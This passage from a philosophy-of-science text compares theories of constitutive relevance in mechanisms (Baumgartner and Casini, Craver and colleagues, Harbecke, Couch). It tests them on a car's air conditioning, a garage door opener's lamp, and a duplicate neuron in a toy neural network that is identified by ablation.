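Baumgartner and Casini turn the objection into a theory of their own. If nobody can change a phenomenon without changing some constituent, perhaps that is what constitution consists in. On their No De-Coupling theory, a part is a constituent of a phenomenon if and only if it belongs to a group of parts that meets four conditions, relative to some set of factors that includes the phenomenon. Baumgartner and Casini state them in 2025 as follows, in slightly more technical terms:

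1. *Parthood.* Whatever the members of the group do takes place within the phenomenon.
2. *Coupling.* Every cause of the phenomenon in the set of factors is also a cause of at least one member of the group.
3. *Minimality.* If we remove any member, the remaining group no longer satisfies Coupling.
4. *No De-Coupling.* The coupling survives every enlargement of the set of factors.

The fourth condition serves the same purpose as the permanence requirement in Baumgartner's theory of causation. It excludes merely coincidental couplings, since a phenomenon and its constituents stay together whatever we add. According to the theory, constitution is the best explanation of this, because a model with only common causes does not explain why every attempt to separate them fails.

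Like permanence, the fourth condition can only be partly confirmed. Researchers have to vary their manipulations and background conditions as widely as they can. If they find a cause that changes the phenomenon without changing any member of the group, they have refuted the claim about that group, but they have not shown that a particular member is inert, because it may belong to another group that passes. *Constitutive relevance in interlevel experiments* argues that the theory describes research on memory and long-term potentiation more adequately than mutual manipulability does.

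Minimality is supposed to exclude inert parts. Consider a group made up of the engine, the transmission, the wheels, the air conditioning and the ashtray. Starting the engine starts both the cruise and the air conditioning, and an accident may stop the car and bend the ashtray. But starting the engine also changes the engine itself, and Baumgartner and Casini assume that the accident damages the engine too. Every cause of the cruise therefore affects at least one of the first three members, so the air conditioning and the ashtray are redundant.

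### Putting the air conditioning in the engine's place

Baumgartner and Casini test only this enlarged group. They never substitute the air conditioning for the engine, so the test that follows is not theirs.

A group made up of the air conditioning, the transmission and the wheels is coupled with the cruise, but it is not minimal. Cutting off the fuel changes all three parts, pressing the clutch changes the transmission and the wheels, and applying the brakes changes the wheels. The transmission and the wheels cover all these causes by themselves, so the air conditioning is redundant, which is the correct result.

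Unfortunately, the engine is redundant for the same reason. It would be needed only if some cause changed the engine and the cruise without changing the transmission or the wheels, and there is no such cause if the engine moves the car only through them. The transmission is then redundant too, because anything that changes the cruise by way of the transmission also changes the wheels, so only the wheels are left. A group without the wheels doesn't cover the brakes unless it includes something that the wheels drive, such as a speedometer, and including that would make the engine redundant again.

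So far the influence runs only from the engine to the wheels. When a real car is in gear, the wheels also influence the engine, and braking slows it. Anything that changes the car's speed may then change the engine's speed, so the engine alone is coupled with the cruise. Since a group with one member is trivially minimal, the engine counts as a constituent after all. But the air conditioning's compressor turns with the engine, so the air conditioning alone is also coupled with the cruise and counts as a constituent.

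Minimality does not prevent this, because it requires comparing a group only with what remains when members are removed, not with rival groups. Baumgartner and Casini could demand that a constituent belong to every minimal group, but this would conflict with their treatment of the kidneys. They count both kidneys as constituents of the regulation of blood concentration because each belongs to some minimal group, though possibly not the same one.

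The fourth condition offers a better defence. Suppose that a button on the steering wheel can change the car's speed only slightly. It affects the engine and the cruise but not whether the air conditioning is on, so the coupling between the air conditioning and the cruise breaks. But the button also affects how fast the compressor turns, so the coupling returns if we describe the air conditioning by its compressor's speed. Whether the air conditioning helps to move the car should not depend on how we describe it. The disc on the crankshaft is an even harder case for this defence, because it turns exactly as the engine does.

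Baumgartner and Casini also argue informally that the air conditioning should be excluded because causes of the cruise affect it only through the engine. This can't be the whole reason, since the accelerator also affects the wheels only through the engine. The difference is that the turning wheels move the car, whereas the air conditioning only cools the people in it.

One possible repair follows Baumgartner's treatment of indirect causes. After finding a minimal group, we could add any part that acts on one of its members through a chain of causes. In the one-way version of the car, this restores the engine and the transmission but not the air conditioning. However, we would need to know the direction of causation among the parts, which the four conditions do not supply. Chains seem to be a wider problem for this family of theories. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*,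 argues that the later proposal by Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel also fails for mechanisms whose activities form a causal chain.

### Constituents as links between input and output

Craver, Glennan and Povich describe a phenomenon as a process that leads from an input to an output, and hold that a constituent is whatever lies causally between the two. Their main example is a roundworm that backs up when someone taps its head. The tap is the input, the backward movement is the output, and a touch-sensitive neuron is one of the constituents.

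This also gives them an answer to the objection about interventions. When an experimenter taps the worm, the tap is an ordinary cause at the start of the process, not an intervention on the whole process. The neuron's firing is one of the tap's later effects, so no whole has to act on its own parts.

They propose three experiments and a further condition, which together suffice to show that a part is a constituent:

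- The experimenter taps the worm while inhibiting the neuron, and the worm's response changes or fails.
- The experimenter stimulates the neuron directly, and the worm backs up.
- The experimenter taps the worm, and the neuron fires as the worm backs up.
- The neuron's activity is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, in all three experiments.

The last condition guards against a false match. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes the neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill the neuron. But a light touch can't kill it, because touching the head and killing the neuron involve different ranges of its firing rate.

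Craver and colleagues do not discuss the car, but their account can be applied to it. The input is pressure on the accelerator, and the output is the car's movement. The engine, transmission and wheels lie between them. The accelerator affects the air conditioning through the engine, but the air conditioning does not affect the movement, so it is on a side branch and does not count as a component. The ashtray does not count either, because it is not on any branch. The engine does count, even though it affects the movement only through the wheels, because a part's contribution can pass entirely through later parts of the chain.

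### The objections in *Ergo*

In a 2025 article in *Ergo*, Baumgartner and Casini object that the three experiments cannot show that a part is not a constituent. Passing them is enough to show that a part is a constituent, but it is not necessary, so the air conditioning might fail them and still be one. This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but less so of the definition. If a constituent is defined as a part that lies on a causal path between input and output, the air conditioning is not one, and Baumgartner and Casini themselves mention established methods for finding out what lies on such a path.

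They also find the word "between" unclear and distinguish three things it could mean. One is that the part lies on a causal path from input to output. In that case, either of the first two experiments, combined with the third, would be enough, and the matching condition would have no purpose.

It could instead mean that influence passes from the input through the part to the output. This is a stronger requirement. A drug may lower a hormone, and a low enough level of the hormone may make hair grow, but the drug will not make hair grow if it cannot lower the hormone far enough. Baumgartner and Casini construct a system in which a part passes all the experiments although no influence passes through it. The part can affect the output only under background conditions in which it does not respond to the input. An experimenter who runs the experiments under different conditions will wrongly conclude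 that the part is a constituent. To avoid this, the experimenter should keep the background stable, block the other routes, and check whether the input still affects the output.

Finally, "between" might cover stable conditions that the process depends on. Craver and colleagues count the bottom bracket of a bicycle as a constituent of cycling. The bracket holds the spindle that connects the pedals, and the bicycle will not move without it. But pedalling does not change the bracket, so Baumgartner and Casini deny that it lies causally between pedalling and moving. If every condition that affects the process counted, gravity and mild weather would be constituents of cycling too. Limiting the conditions to parts of the bicycle would exclude gravity, but it would bring back the idea of a whole object that performs the phenomenon, which Craver and colleagues wanted to avoid.

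The limit would not be strict enough for the car in any case. The ashtray has some weight, and weight affects how quickly a car responds to its accelerator, so a definition that admits every stable part with an influence on the process would admit the ashtray. The path reading excludes the ashtray, but it also excludes the bracket.

Kistler accepts the objection to mutual manipulability but also rejects causal betweenness. An engine is made up of pistons and other parts, which have parts of their own, and a chain of causes does not represent this. He argues that the view leaves no levels, only chains of activities at some fundamental level whose existence is doubtful. Craver and colleagues maintain that levels remain, because the whole process is at a higher level than its stages. Kistler instead proposes building a separate causal model for each candidate part, then combining the models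 using what researchers know about where and when each activity takes place.

A regularity theorist could borrow the idea of a path from input to output, but would first have to say in terms of regularities which parts are on it. This is difficult for a part like the disc on the crankshaft. Craver and colleagues can exclude the disc because the car would still move if someone removed it, whereas a regularity theorist can exclude it only if someone, at some time, actually removes it and drives the car. Craver and colleagues do find Mackie's INUS conditions appealing as an account of types of mechanism, but they think more work is needed to combine them with their own view.

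## A dead-end branch inside a mechanism

In *Two challenges for a boolean approach to constitutive inference*, Harbecke (2018) considers two ways an inert part might pass for a working part on his own account. In one, a second chain of causes runs in the same place as the mechanism but has no effect on the phenomenon. In the other, the mechanism has a dead-end branch, like the air conditioning in the car. He concludes that his method for identifying constituents handles both correctly. He seems right about the parallel chain, as long as the two chains vary independently, but whether he is right about the dead end depends on which experiments the method allows.

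### Comparing matched situations

The method starts from difference tests, which compare situations with and without the candidate part. Harbecke's example is a 2007 study in which Domes and colleagues gave people either the hormone oxytocin or a placebo through the nose 45 minutes before a brain scan. In his simplified version, a certain activation of the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, occurs only in the oxytocin group, so oxytocin partly constitutes that activation. *Oxytocin attenuates amygdala responses to emotional faces regardless of valence* in fact reported that oxytocin reduced amygdala responses, so the example works better as an illustration than as a summary of the study.

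The inference also requires homogeneity. If the oxytocin group had slept better, for example, sleep might explain the difference. Harbecke adapts this requirement from Mill's method of difference and considers his version just strong enough to make the inferences decisive.

Testing several parts together requires observing more situations. Two candidates can be active or inactive in four combinations, and three candidates in eight. The method requires checking whether the phenomenon occurs in each combination, but Harbecke's chapter *Constitutive Inference and the Problem of a Complete Variation of Factors* (2018) acknowledges that such complete variation is often impossible. The parts of a mechanism causally affect one another, so changing one usually changes others.

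### Testing a mechanism slice by slice

Harbecke describes his structures only with letters, F1 to F7 for the activities of the parts and G for the phenomenon. A garage door opener (which is not his example) fits his lists for the dead-end case:

- F1: the motor has mains power
- F2: the safety catch is closed
- F3: the receiver picks up a signal from the remote control
- F4: the motor circuit is live, which happens exactly when F1 and F2 hold
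- F5: a small lamp on the receiver lights up, which happens exactly when F3 holds
- F6: a relay, or electrical switch, closes, which also happens exactly when F3 holds
- F7: the motor turns, which happens exactly when F4 and F6 hold

The receiver has its own battery, so the relay and the lamp, which is the dead end, do not need the mains. G is the opener's opening of the door, and we can tell it is happening because the door rises.

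The motor never turns while the catch is open, so researchers cannot observe F7 without F2. They could turn the motor with a hand crank, but Harbecke holds that such interventions would violate homogeneity. Using the crank would also hide what the catch contributes, because the door would rise whether or not the catch was closed.

His solution is to test parts together only if none of them is a causal descendant of another, meaning a direct or indirect effect of it. He calls this condition independent instantiability. If all the parts in such a set belong to the mechanism, the set is a mechanism slice, rather like a cut across a cable. Researchers then test the largest sets that satisfy the condition, which he calls maximal. Harbecke gives these results for the dead-end case, leaving aside background conditions:

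| Maximal set | Condition that the method finds minimally sufficient for G |
|---|---|
| F1, F2, F3 | F1 and F2 and F3 |
| F1, F2, F5, F6 | F1 and F2 and F6 |
| F3, F4 | F3 and F4 |
| F4, F5, F6 | F4 and F6 |
| F5, F7 | F7 |

F5 belongs to three of the sets but appears in none of the conditions. The other six factors each appear at least once, so they count as constituents and F5 does not.

Slicing also helps with a difficulty from the car example, where the turning wheels made the engine redundant. The turning motor would likewise make the signal redundant if researchers tested the two together, but they belong to different slices.

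The parallel chain is easier to exclude. Suppose a thermostat in the opener's housing starts a fan. If the thermostat switches on and off while the power, the catch and the signal stay the same, the door behaves no differently, so neither the thermostat nor the fan appears in any condition. This assumes nothing connects the two chains. If the signal from the remote control also started the fan, the fan would be a second dead end.

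### The lamp and the relay

Independent instantiability prevents a cause and its effect from being tested together, but not two effects of one cause. Neither the lamp's lighting nor the relay's closing causes the other, so both can belong to the same set. Yet one never happens without the other, because the signal is the only cause of each. The hooters and the Londoners' departure had the same structure.

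Harbecke raises this worry himself in a footnote, noting that F3 is sufficient for both F5 and F6. He does not write out the resulting table or compare it with his other diagram, so the following check is not his. Only four of the eight possible combinations of F4, F5 and F6 occur.

| Row | F4: circuit live | F5: lamp lit | F6: relay closed | Door opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
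| 2 | yes | yes | no | never occurs |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | never occurs |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | no | yes | no | never occurs |
| 7 | no | no | yes | never occurs |
| 8 | no | no | no | no |

"Circuit live and relay closed" is minimally sufficient for the door's opening, as Harbecke says, but so is "circuit live and lamp lit". Each is also necessary, because it holds whenever the door opens. Four answers fit the rows that occur, and they differ only about rows 2 and 3, which do not occur.

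| What the live circuit needs in order to open the door | Row 2: lamp lit, relay open | Row 3: lamp out, relay closed |
|---|---|---|
| The relay | stays shut | opens |
| The lamp | opens | stays shut |
| Both | stays shut | stays shut |
| Either | opens | opens |

The third answer is plausible. Suppose the manufacturer adds a light sensor, and the motor can lift the door only while the sensor detects the lamp. The lamp is now a working part, and the opener has the structure of Harbecke's first diagram, in which F5 and F7 jointly cause the output and all seven factors are constituents. The door still opens exactly when the motor has power, the catch is closed and the signal arrives. The lamp still lights exactly when the signal arrives. A complete record of the seven factors and the door would therefore be the same for both openers. Recording the sensor too would not distinguish them, since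 a sensor connected to nothing would respond to the lamp in the same way.

Harbecke nevertheless finds that F4, F5 and F6 are all needed in the first diagram, but only F4 and F6 in the dead-end case. If only the four rows above occur, the two diagrams have the same table, so these results cannot both come from it.

The set F5 and F7 has a similar problem. The motor never turns unless the lamp is lit, so the motor's turning is sufficient for the door to open and the lamp counts as redundant. This is correct for the first opener but wrong for the one with the sensor, which has the same rows but needs the lamp.

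If we removed "circuit live and lamp lit" from the list because "circuit live and relay closed" already covers every opening, we would have to remove the relay too, because the turning of the motor also covers every opening. To count parts from every slice as constituents, Harbecke has to let the relay's condition and the motor's each form a complete list by itself. The lamp's condition can then do so too. Since the lamp is also inside the opener, and the overlap clause applies to it just as it does to the relay, it satisfies his definition of a constituent.

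### Unscrewing the lamp

In his footnote, Harbecke replies that experimenters can test F5 and F6 by changing each directly, without going through their causes. An engineer could unscrew the lamp and press the remote control, which gives row 3, and then put the lamp back and jam the relay open, which gives row 2. If the door opens the first time and stays shut the second, the relay is a working part and the lamp is not.

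She needs both experiments. If she only unscrews the lamp and the door opens, she knows that the door doesn't need the lamp, but the lamp might still be able to open it if the relay failed. If she only jams the relay and the door stays shut, the door might need the lamp as well as the relay. The regularities don't exclude the lamp in that case either, because "circuit live, lamp lit and relay not jammed" would still cover every opening, in the same way that "the hooters sound without a drill" could cover every departure at five o'clock.

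The reply solves the problem if the method permits such experiments. But when Harbecke discusses the chain from F2 to F7, he rejects a direct intervention on F7 because it would violate homogeneity. Unscrewing the lamp while the signal arrives looks like the same kind of intervention, and he does not explain why it is allowed when the intervention on F7 is not.

The most natural way to reconcile the two passages is to drop the claim that direct interventions violate homogeneity. Harbecke would still have his other reason for testing in slices, that cranking the motor hides the catch's contribution. Unscrewing the lamp hides nothing about the relay. On this reading, the method gives the right answer about dead ends, but only where someone can reach one branch without disturbing the other, and it no longer relies on what the system does when left alone.

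He could instead forbid two effects of one cause from appearing in the same set. The engineer would then test the lamp and the relay in separate sets. In each test, the part left out would change along with the part tested, so homogeneity would rule out any conclusion. The method would no longer count the lamp as a constituent, but it could not identify the relay as one either.

The lamp's lighting and the relay's closing always occur together, but they are not the same type if instances are regions of space and time, as Harbecke treats them, because the lamp and the relay occupy different regions. This would be true even under a looser standard than David Lewis's, on which types are guaranteed to be identical only if they *necessarily* have the same instances. A note in *Constitutive Inference and the Problem of a Complete Variation of Factors* departs from Lewis's view.

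Ordinary faults may supply the missing rows without an experiment, since bulbs burn out and relays stick. Casini and Baumgartner, in *Constitution and Causal Roles*, rely on this kind of noise in an alternative method. They propose that a part is a constituent if it helps to account for why the phenomenon has the causes and effects it has, and they use statistical tests of dependence to find such parts. They point out that these tests can fail if there is no noise. In a chain of three events that always follow one another, the first event makes the second look irrelevant to the third, although the second is its direct cause. Replacing regularities with probabilities would therefore not distinguish a lamp from a relay if neither ever fails.

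### What researchers have to know in advance

Critics have objected that Harbecke's method relies entirely on causal knowledge. Gebharter raised this objection in print, and Casini in a comment on a conference talk in 2017. Researchers have to know which parts are causal descendants of which before they can choose a set to test, and if they already know all the causal connections, they don't need the test.

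Harbecke accepts that the charge has a "true core". If researchers know every causal connection among the parts, and varying each part under homogeneity changes the output, they can infer that every such part located within the phenomenon is a constituent. He replies that scientists almost never know this much, and that the method requires them to know only which candidates are causally independent of one another. To test a single candidate, he says, they need no prior causal knowledge.

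This seems too optimistic. Suppose the engineer tests only the lamp. When she presses the remote control, the lamp lights and the door opens, and when she does not press it, neither happens, so the lamp passes the test. Harbecke would object that the relay changed too, so the situations were not homogeneous. But to notice this, the engineer has to know that the relay is there and that it might matter.

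Another version of the charge is that researchers could look for the causes of the output, here the door's rising, and ignore constitution. Harbecke answers that constituents are often too fine-grained to cause the output. If a door opens whenever its motor turns, the motor's turning at exactly 900 revolutions per minute may be too specific to be the cause. This reply is somewhat convincing when the constituent is a molecule in the brain and the output is a person's behaviour in a group. It is less convincing for the opener, whose motor surely causes the door to rise, and it fits badly with Harbecke's first diagram, where two constituents jointly cause the output.

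Critics also argue that phenomena take time, so a change in a part could cause a change in a later stage of the phenomenon, and ordinary causal inference would then be enough. Harbecke repeats the point about fine grain and adds that cognitive scientists usually can't observe such stages, because they see only the behaviour a phenomenon produces.

Harbecke also replies to the objection that interventions on parts and phenomena are always confounded. Suppose a researcher intervenes on the dead end F5 and G changes. F5 did not cause this change, and G cannot change unless one of its constituents does, so at least one of F1, F2, F3, F4, F6 and F7 must have changed too. This violates homogeneity, so the researcher may not conclude anything about F5. Harbecke grants that a researcher who overlooks the other change will draw a false conclusion, but he regards this as the researcher's mistake, not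 a fault in the method.

This successfully defends the method's validity, because the method never leads from true assumptions to a false conclusion about F5. But if pressing the remote control is the only way to change the lamp, every test of the lamp also changes the relay, and the method yields no conclusion about the lamp. Baumgartner and Casini's complaint that such experiments leave the question open is therefore correct in this case.

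Harbecke admits that researchers can know only inductively that homogeneity holds. He treats this as a practical problem, although in his conclusion he calls it "unsolvable in principle". He also admits that he has supplied no method for finding out which parts are causally independent, and suggests borrowing one from regularity theories of causation such as Baumgartner's. But Baumgartner's theory requires each effect to have at least two alternative causes. The signal, the lamp and the relay each occur exactly when the other two do, so we cannot tell from their regularities which of them causes the others.

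The same difficulty appears in a later paper by Mierau, Harbecke and Schmidt, *Uncovering Constitutive-Mechanistic Models in the Cognitive and Biological Sciences*. It presents a computer program that takes a table of which factors occur together, and the level of each factor, and returns every mechanistic model that fits. If several factors always occur together, the program tries the possible causal arrangements among them. Its rules allow nine arrangements of the signal, the lamp and the relay: six chains, and three in which one factor causes the other two.

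Mierau and colleagues accept that such tables often fit many models. More factors or observations may reduce the number. Researchers can also add what they already know about the causal connections, but Mierau and colleagues concede that the program was meant to provide this information. They also consider preferring simpler models, but this would not help with the opener, because a model in which the lamp takes the place of the relay is just as simple.

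### Whether the definition needs causal facts

Harbecke's definition mentions only regularities and the relation of part to whole, so whether the lamp is a constituent does not depend on anyone's causal *knowledge*, including the engineer's. It may still depend on causal *facts*. Whenever a minimally sufficient condition holds, the phenomenon occurs, so the lamp's status depends on which situations "whenever" covers.

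Suppose the regularity covers only what actually happens, and no lamp of this type ever goes out while its relay is working. The lamp is then a constituent by definition. An engineer who traces the wiring and concludes that the lamp does nothing would be wrong, which is hard to believe.

Suppose instead that "whenever" also covers what would happen if someone unscrewed the lamp. The definition then excludes the lamp, as it should. But what would happen depends on whether the lamp influences the door, which is a causal matter. On this reading, the approach loses much of what Harbecke considers its beauty, which is that it can define constitution almost entirely by which types occur where and when.

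A regularity theorist could try to recover those causal facts from regularities in other systems. Many other devices contain lamps and relays, and in many of them a lamp has failed while a relay kept working. The theorist could use these cases to support general laws about electrical circuits, then infer from the laws what would happen if the lamp failed in an opener where it never does. This reply is promising for standard components, but it helps less with a part that exists in only one kind of system and has never varied independently of its neighbours there.

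## A duplicate neuron with no outgoing connection

An artificial neural network can easily contain a part that never varies independently of a working part. For example, a toy network with weights set by hand has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either on (1) or off (0). Both inputs feed two hidden threshold units, h1 and h2. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total reaches a fixed threshold. Both units fire when x1 + x2 is at least 2, so they fire only when both inputs are on.

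The output unit fires when 1·h1 + 0·h2 is at least 1. Because the connection from h2 has weight zero, the output always has the same value as h1. The phenomenon is the network's signalling that both inputs are on, which we detect by the output firing. h1 is a constituent of this phenomenon, while h2 is an epiphenomenal part, because the inputs affect it but it contributes nothing to the phenomenon.

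| Row | x1 | x2 | h1 fires | h2 fires | Output fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | on | off | no | no | no |
| 3 | off | on | no | no | no |
| 4 | off | off | no | no | no |

"h1 if and only if output" and "h2 if and only if output" are both true in every row of the table, and both are minimal because each mentions only one unit. If we write the longer list "h1 or h2", we can remove either unit but not both, and the table gives no reason to remove one rather than the other. The overlap clause does not distinguish them either, since both units are inside the network and fire at the same time.

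More data cannot separate h1 from h2, because the four rows already include every possible input. The lamp and the relay in the garage door opener also had the same pattern, but their patterns would differ if the bulb burned out. If a regularity theorist counts every unit that appears in some minimal list, the idle h2 is a constituent, but counting only units that appear in every minimal list excludes h1 as well.

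The table would be the same if the weights from h1 and h2 to the output were 0 and 1, 1 and 1, or ½ and ½, because the output would still fire only in row 1. h2 contributes to the output with each of these weights but not with the original ones. A definition based only on these four rows has to give h2 the same status in all four networks, so it is wrong about h2 in at least one of them.

### A third input

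The tie disappears if something else can make h2 fire. We can add an input x3 and a hidden unit h3 that copies x3, and let h2 fire when x1 + x2 + 2·x3 is at least 2. Now h2 fires when x1 and x2 are both on, and also whenever x3 is on. The unit h1 is unchanged, and the output still copies it.

| Row | x1 | x2 | x3 | h1 fires | h2 fires | h3 fires | Output fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | on | yes | yes | yes | yes |
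| 2 | on | on | off | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | on | off | on | no | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | on | off | off | no | no | no | no |
| 5 | off | on | on | no | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | off | on | off | no | no | no | no |
| 7 | off | off | on | no | yes | yes | no |
| 8 | off | off | off | no | no | no | no |

This is the hooter case again, with h1 as the clock, h2 as the Manchester hooters and h3 as the fire drill. "h2 without h3" is sufficient for the output, because it holds only in row 2. It is also minimal. h2 alone is not sufficient, as row 3 shows, and neither is the silence of h3, as row 4 shows. The full list of minimally sufficient conditions among the hidden units is therefore:

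h1 or (h2 without h3)

If we remove "h2 without h3", h1 still covers rows 1 and 2, the only rows in which the output fires. If we remove h1 instead, nothing covers row 1. The only shorter list that works is therefore "h1", so h2 is no longer a constituent.

Without row 1, where all three inputs are on, "h2 without h3" again matches the output exactly. The data on which a network is trained or used may well lack such an input. But researchers can supply it themselves and check the output, which is much easier than arranging a five o'clock fire drill in the Manchester example.

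The eight rows would lead us to exclude h2 even if it were a working part. If the outgoing weights of h1 and h2 were ½ each, the output would fire only when both of them did. Since h2 fires whenever h1 does, the output would still fire in rows 1 and 2. In rows 3, 5 and 7 it would receive only ½ and would not fire. Every entry in the table would be the same as before, so we would again remove h2 from the list, although the output would now depend on it.

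No input makes h1 fire without h2. The three hidden units meet Harbecke's condition of independent instantiability, because none of them is an effect of another. Yet only four of their eight possible combinations occur.

### Switching units off

Researchers can produce the missing combinations by ablating a unit. In the two-input network, they could overwrite h1 or h2 with zero in the middle of a run. Here, three such runs follow the original four.

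| Run | x1 | x2 | Researchers switch off | h1 fires | h2 fires | Output fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | nothing | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | on | off | nothing | no | no | no |
| 3 | off | on | nothing | no | no | no |
| 4 | off | off | nothing | no | no | no |
| 5 | on | on | h1 | no | yes | no |
| 6 | on | on | h2 | yes | no | yes |
| 7 | on | off | h2 | no | no | no |

"h2 if and only if output" is false, because h2 fires without the output in run 5 and the output fires without h2 in run 6. "h1 if and only if output" is true in all seven runs, which breaks the tie in favour of h1.

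Researchers need both runs, as the engineer needed both experiments on the lamp and the relay. If they only switched off h1, the condition "h2 fires and nobody has switched off h1" would match the output as well as "h1 fires" does.

Run 7 looks uninformative, but it prevents a spurious regularity that the experiment itself could create. Suppose researchers switched off h2 only when both inputs were on. The output would then fire every time they switched off h2, and the following list would cover every firing without mentioning h1:

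(h2 fires and nobody has switched off h1) or (somebody has switched off h2)

This list fails because in run 7 the researchers switch off h2 and the output stays silent. They also switch off only h2 in run 6, and h2 behaves the same way in both runs, but h1 fires only in run 6.

Runs 5 and 6 also distinguish the four sets of outgoing weights. With the original weights, the output fires only in run 6. With weights of 0 and 1, it fires only in run 5. With weights of 1 and 1 it fires in both, and with ½ and ½ it fires in neither. When the weights are 1 and 1, each unit is a backup for the other. The shortest list is then "h1 or h2", because each unit fires in a run where the other doesn't, so both correctly count as constituents.

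Harbecke's homogeneity requirement is unusually easy to meet in a network, because researchers can repeat a run on the same input, change one number, and check that any other changes result from that one. Ablations can still mislead in larger networks, but in this one the output depends only on h1.

### Whether manipulated runs are just more instances

An account that needs runs 5 to 7 may no longer seem to be a regularity account. Its defenders can answer that a run in which somebody switches off h2 is as much a part of the world's history as any other. A regularity claim is about all instances of certain types, however they come about. Harbecke seems to take this view, since he treats intervening on a factor as interchangeable with comparing situations with and without that factor.

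Defenders can also treat switching off h2 as an ordinary factor, one more cause of h2's silence alongside the absence of an input. Baumgartner's theory of causation already requires every effect to have alternative causes, and switching h2 off supplies one.

Critics can reply that nobody could use the regularities to tell h1 from h2 until somebody intervened, so the distinction depends on the interventions. This fits Woodward's theory of causation, on which causal claims are claims about what would happen under possible interventions. His slogan for it begins "No causal difference without a difference in manipulability relations". In the two-input network, h1 and h2 respond identically to every input, and only manipulation reveals the difference.

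Baumgartner, in *Interdefining Causation and Intervention* (2009), provides an answer to this criticism. He agrees that intervening is one of the best ways to discover causal structure, but denies that we should define causation in terms of intervention. Woodward defines the two notions in terms of each other. Applied to the toy network, Baumgartner's argument runs as follows:

1. To know that switching off h1 is an intervention on h1, we have to know that the switch causes h1's silence.
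2. On Woodward's definition, this means that there is a possible intervention on the switch that changes h1.
3. To know that there is such an intervention, we have to know that something causes a change in the switch. This requires a further intervention, and so on without end.

A similar regress begins when we try to show that the switch can affect the output only through h1. Woodward's reply to this kind of worry is that we plainly recognise some interventions. If a coin toss decides which patients receive a drug, everyone agrees that the toss is an intervention on their treatment. Baumgartner accepts the example but concludes that people must rely on some other notion of causation to recognise the intervention. He suggests that a regularity theory could provide that notion in deterministic cases.

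One might also say that people recognise interventions by rough signs, as they recognise gold by its price. Baumgartner objects that price is a good sign of gold only because chemists can test some gold directly, but nobody could complete Woodward's test even once.

Baumgartner's argument concerns how we could find out about causes. It does not refute the claim that causation consists in manipulability, and he grants that Woodward's definitions are informative. But it gives regularity theorists a good reason not to regard every experiment as a concession to interventionism. They can use ablations as evidence and still define causation and constitution without mentioning interventions.

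Regularity accounts have more trouble with a network that nobody ever manipulates. Because a program can be copied exactly, a single ablation in one copy provides the run that distinguishes h1 from h2 in all the others. But suppose a company uses the only copy for a year and deletes it without ever overwriting a unit. If only actual runs count, no run distinguishes h1 from h2, although one had an outgoing weight of 1 and the other 0.

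As with the lamp, regularity theorists could include what would happen in runs that nobody performs. The weights determine what would happen in those runs, but then the duplicate's outgoing weight of zero is already enough to show that it doesn't affect the output, and the regularities add no further information.

Regularity theorists also have to decide which manipulated runs to include. Somebody could overwrite the output unit with a 1, and the output would then fire without h1. Regularity theorists can list this overwriting as an alternative condition and use the overlap clause to deny that it is a constituent, since it comes from outside the network. If they exclude such runs instead, they need a reason why overwriting h2 is a fair test of h2 and overwriting the output is not. The obvious reason is that overwriting the output affects it by a route that bypasses h2. This is a causal fact,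 so a regularity theory of causation would have to establish it first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* likewise describes an intervention as a causal process that is suitably external to the system.

### Requiring a stronger kind of necessity

Another repair would build on Couch's view that a mechanism guarantees its capacity more strongly than a cause guarantees its effect. One could require that h2's firing guarantee the output, not just accompany it in every actual run. Couch does not offer this as a test for inert parts. He also leaves open what this stronger guarantee consists in, though he mentions Strevens's revision of Mackie as one way to develop the idea.

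One clear advantage of the requirement is that h2 would be irrelevant even in the deleted network, on which nobody performed runs 5 to 7. Those runs would only be evidence that h2 is irrelevant.

However, a stronger connection does not by itself exclude h2. The network's weights allow us to infer the output from h2 as strictly as from h1:

1. h2 fires, and its incoming weights let it fire only if both inputs are on. So both inputs are on.
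2. The incoming weights of h1 make it fire whenever both inputs are on. So h1 fires.
3. The outgoing weight of h1 makes the output fire whenever h1 does. So the output fires.

Every step is arithmetic. h2's firing is not redundant in this argument either, because the weights alone do not make any neuron fire. This is Mackie's argument about the hooters, with arithmetic in place of causal regularities.

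We can exclude h2 if the necessity also covers networks with other weights. The condition for h1 is only that h1 fires and its outgoing weight is 1. The condition for h2 must include the incoming weights of both units and the outgoing weight of h1. Whenever the condition for h2 holds, so does the condition for h1. The reverse is not true, because in some possible networks h1 fires and h2 does not. A list that covers all these networks therefore does not need h2.

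This works, but it needs Harbecke's requirement of a minimally necessary disjunction, which Couch's definition lacks. It also makes h2's status depend on networks nobody has built, which means giving up the aim of defining constitution by what actually occurs together.

The requirement may also exclude h1. When a real computer runs the network, it calculates h1 before the output, and a power failure in between would prevent the output from firing. The firing of h1 therefore only causes the output to fire and does not guarantee it in any stronger sense. We could restore the guarantee by including the output unit's own firing in the mechanism. But that firing alone guarantees the signal, so h1 would become redundant, as the engine did when the mechanism included the turning wheels.

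Couch could instead use his reply about the kidneys, that a part is necessary if its role in what actually happened could not be eliminated. This gives the right answer about h2, which plays no such role. But, as with the kidneys, we would already have to know which unit played such a role.

### Changing one part on each level

Baumgartner and colleagues propose a test that relies on interventions from the start. They accept that an intervention on a phenomenon also changes a constituent by a separate route, but require that it change only one thing on each level of parts. An intervention on a part is *horizontally surgical* if it meets three conditions:

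1. It causes a change in the part.
2. If it changes both the part and the phenomenon, the two changes happen at the same time.
3. It directly changes at most one activity on every level below the phenomenon.

They prove that if such an intervention changes both a part and the phenomenon, the part is a constituent. The proof assumes that a phenomenon cannot change unless some constituent on every lower level changes at the same moment, and that simultaneous changes do not cause each other.

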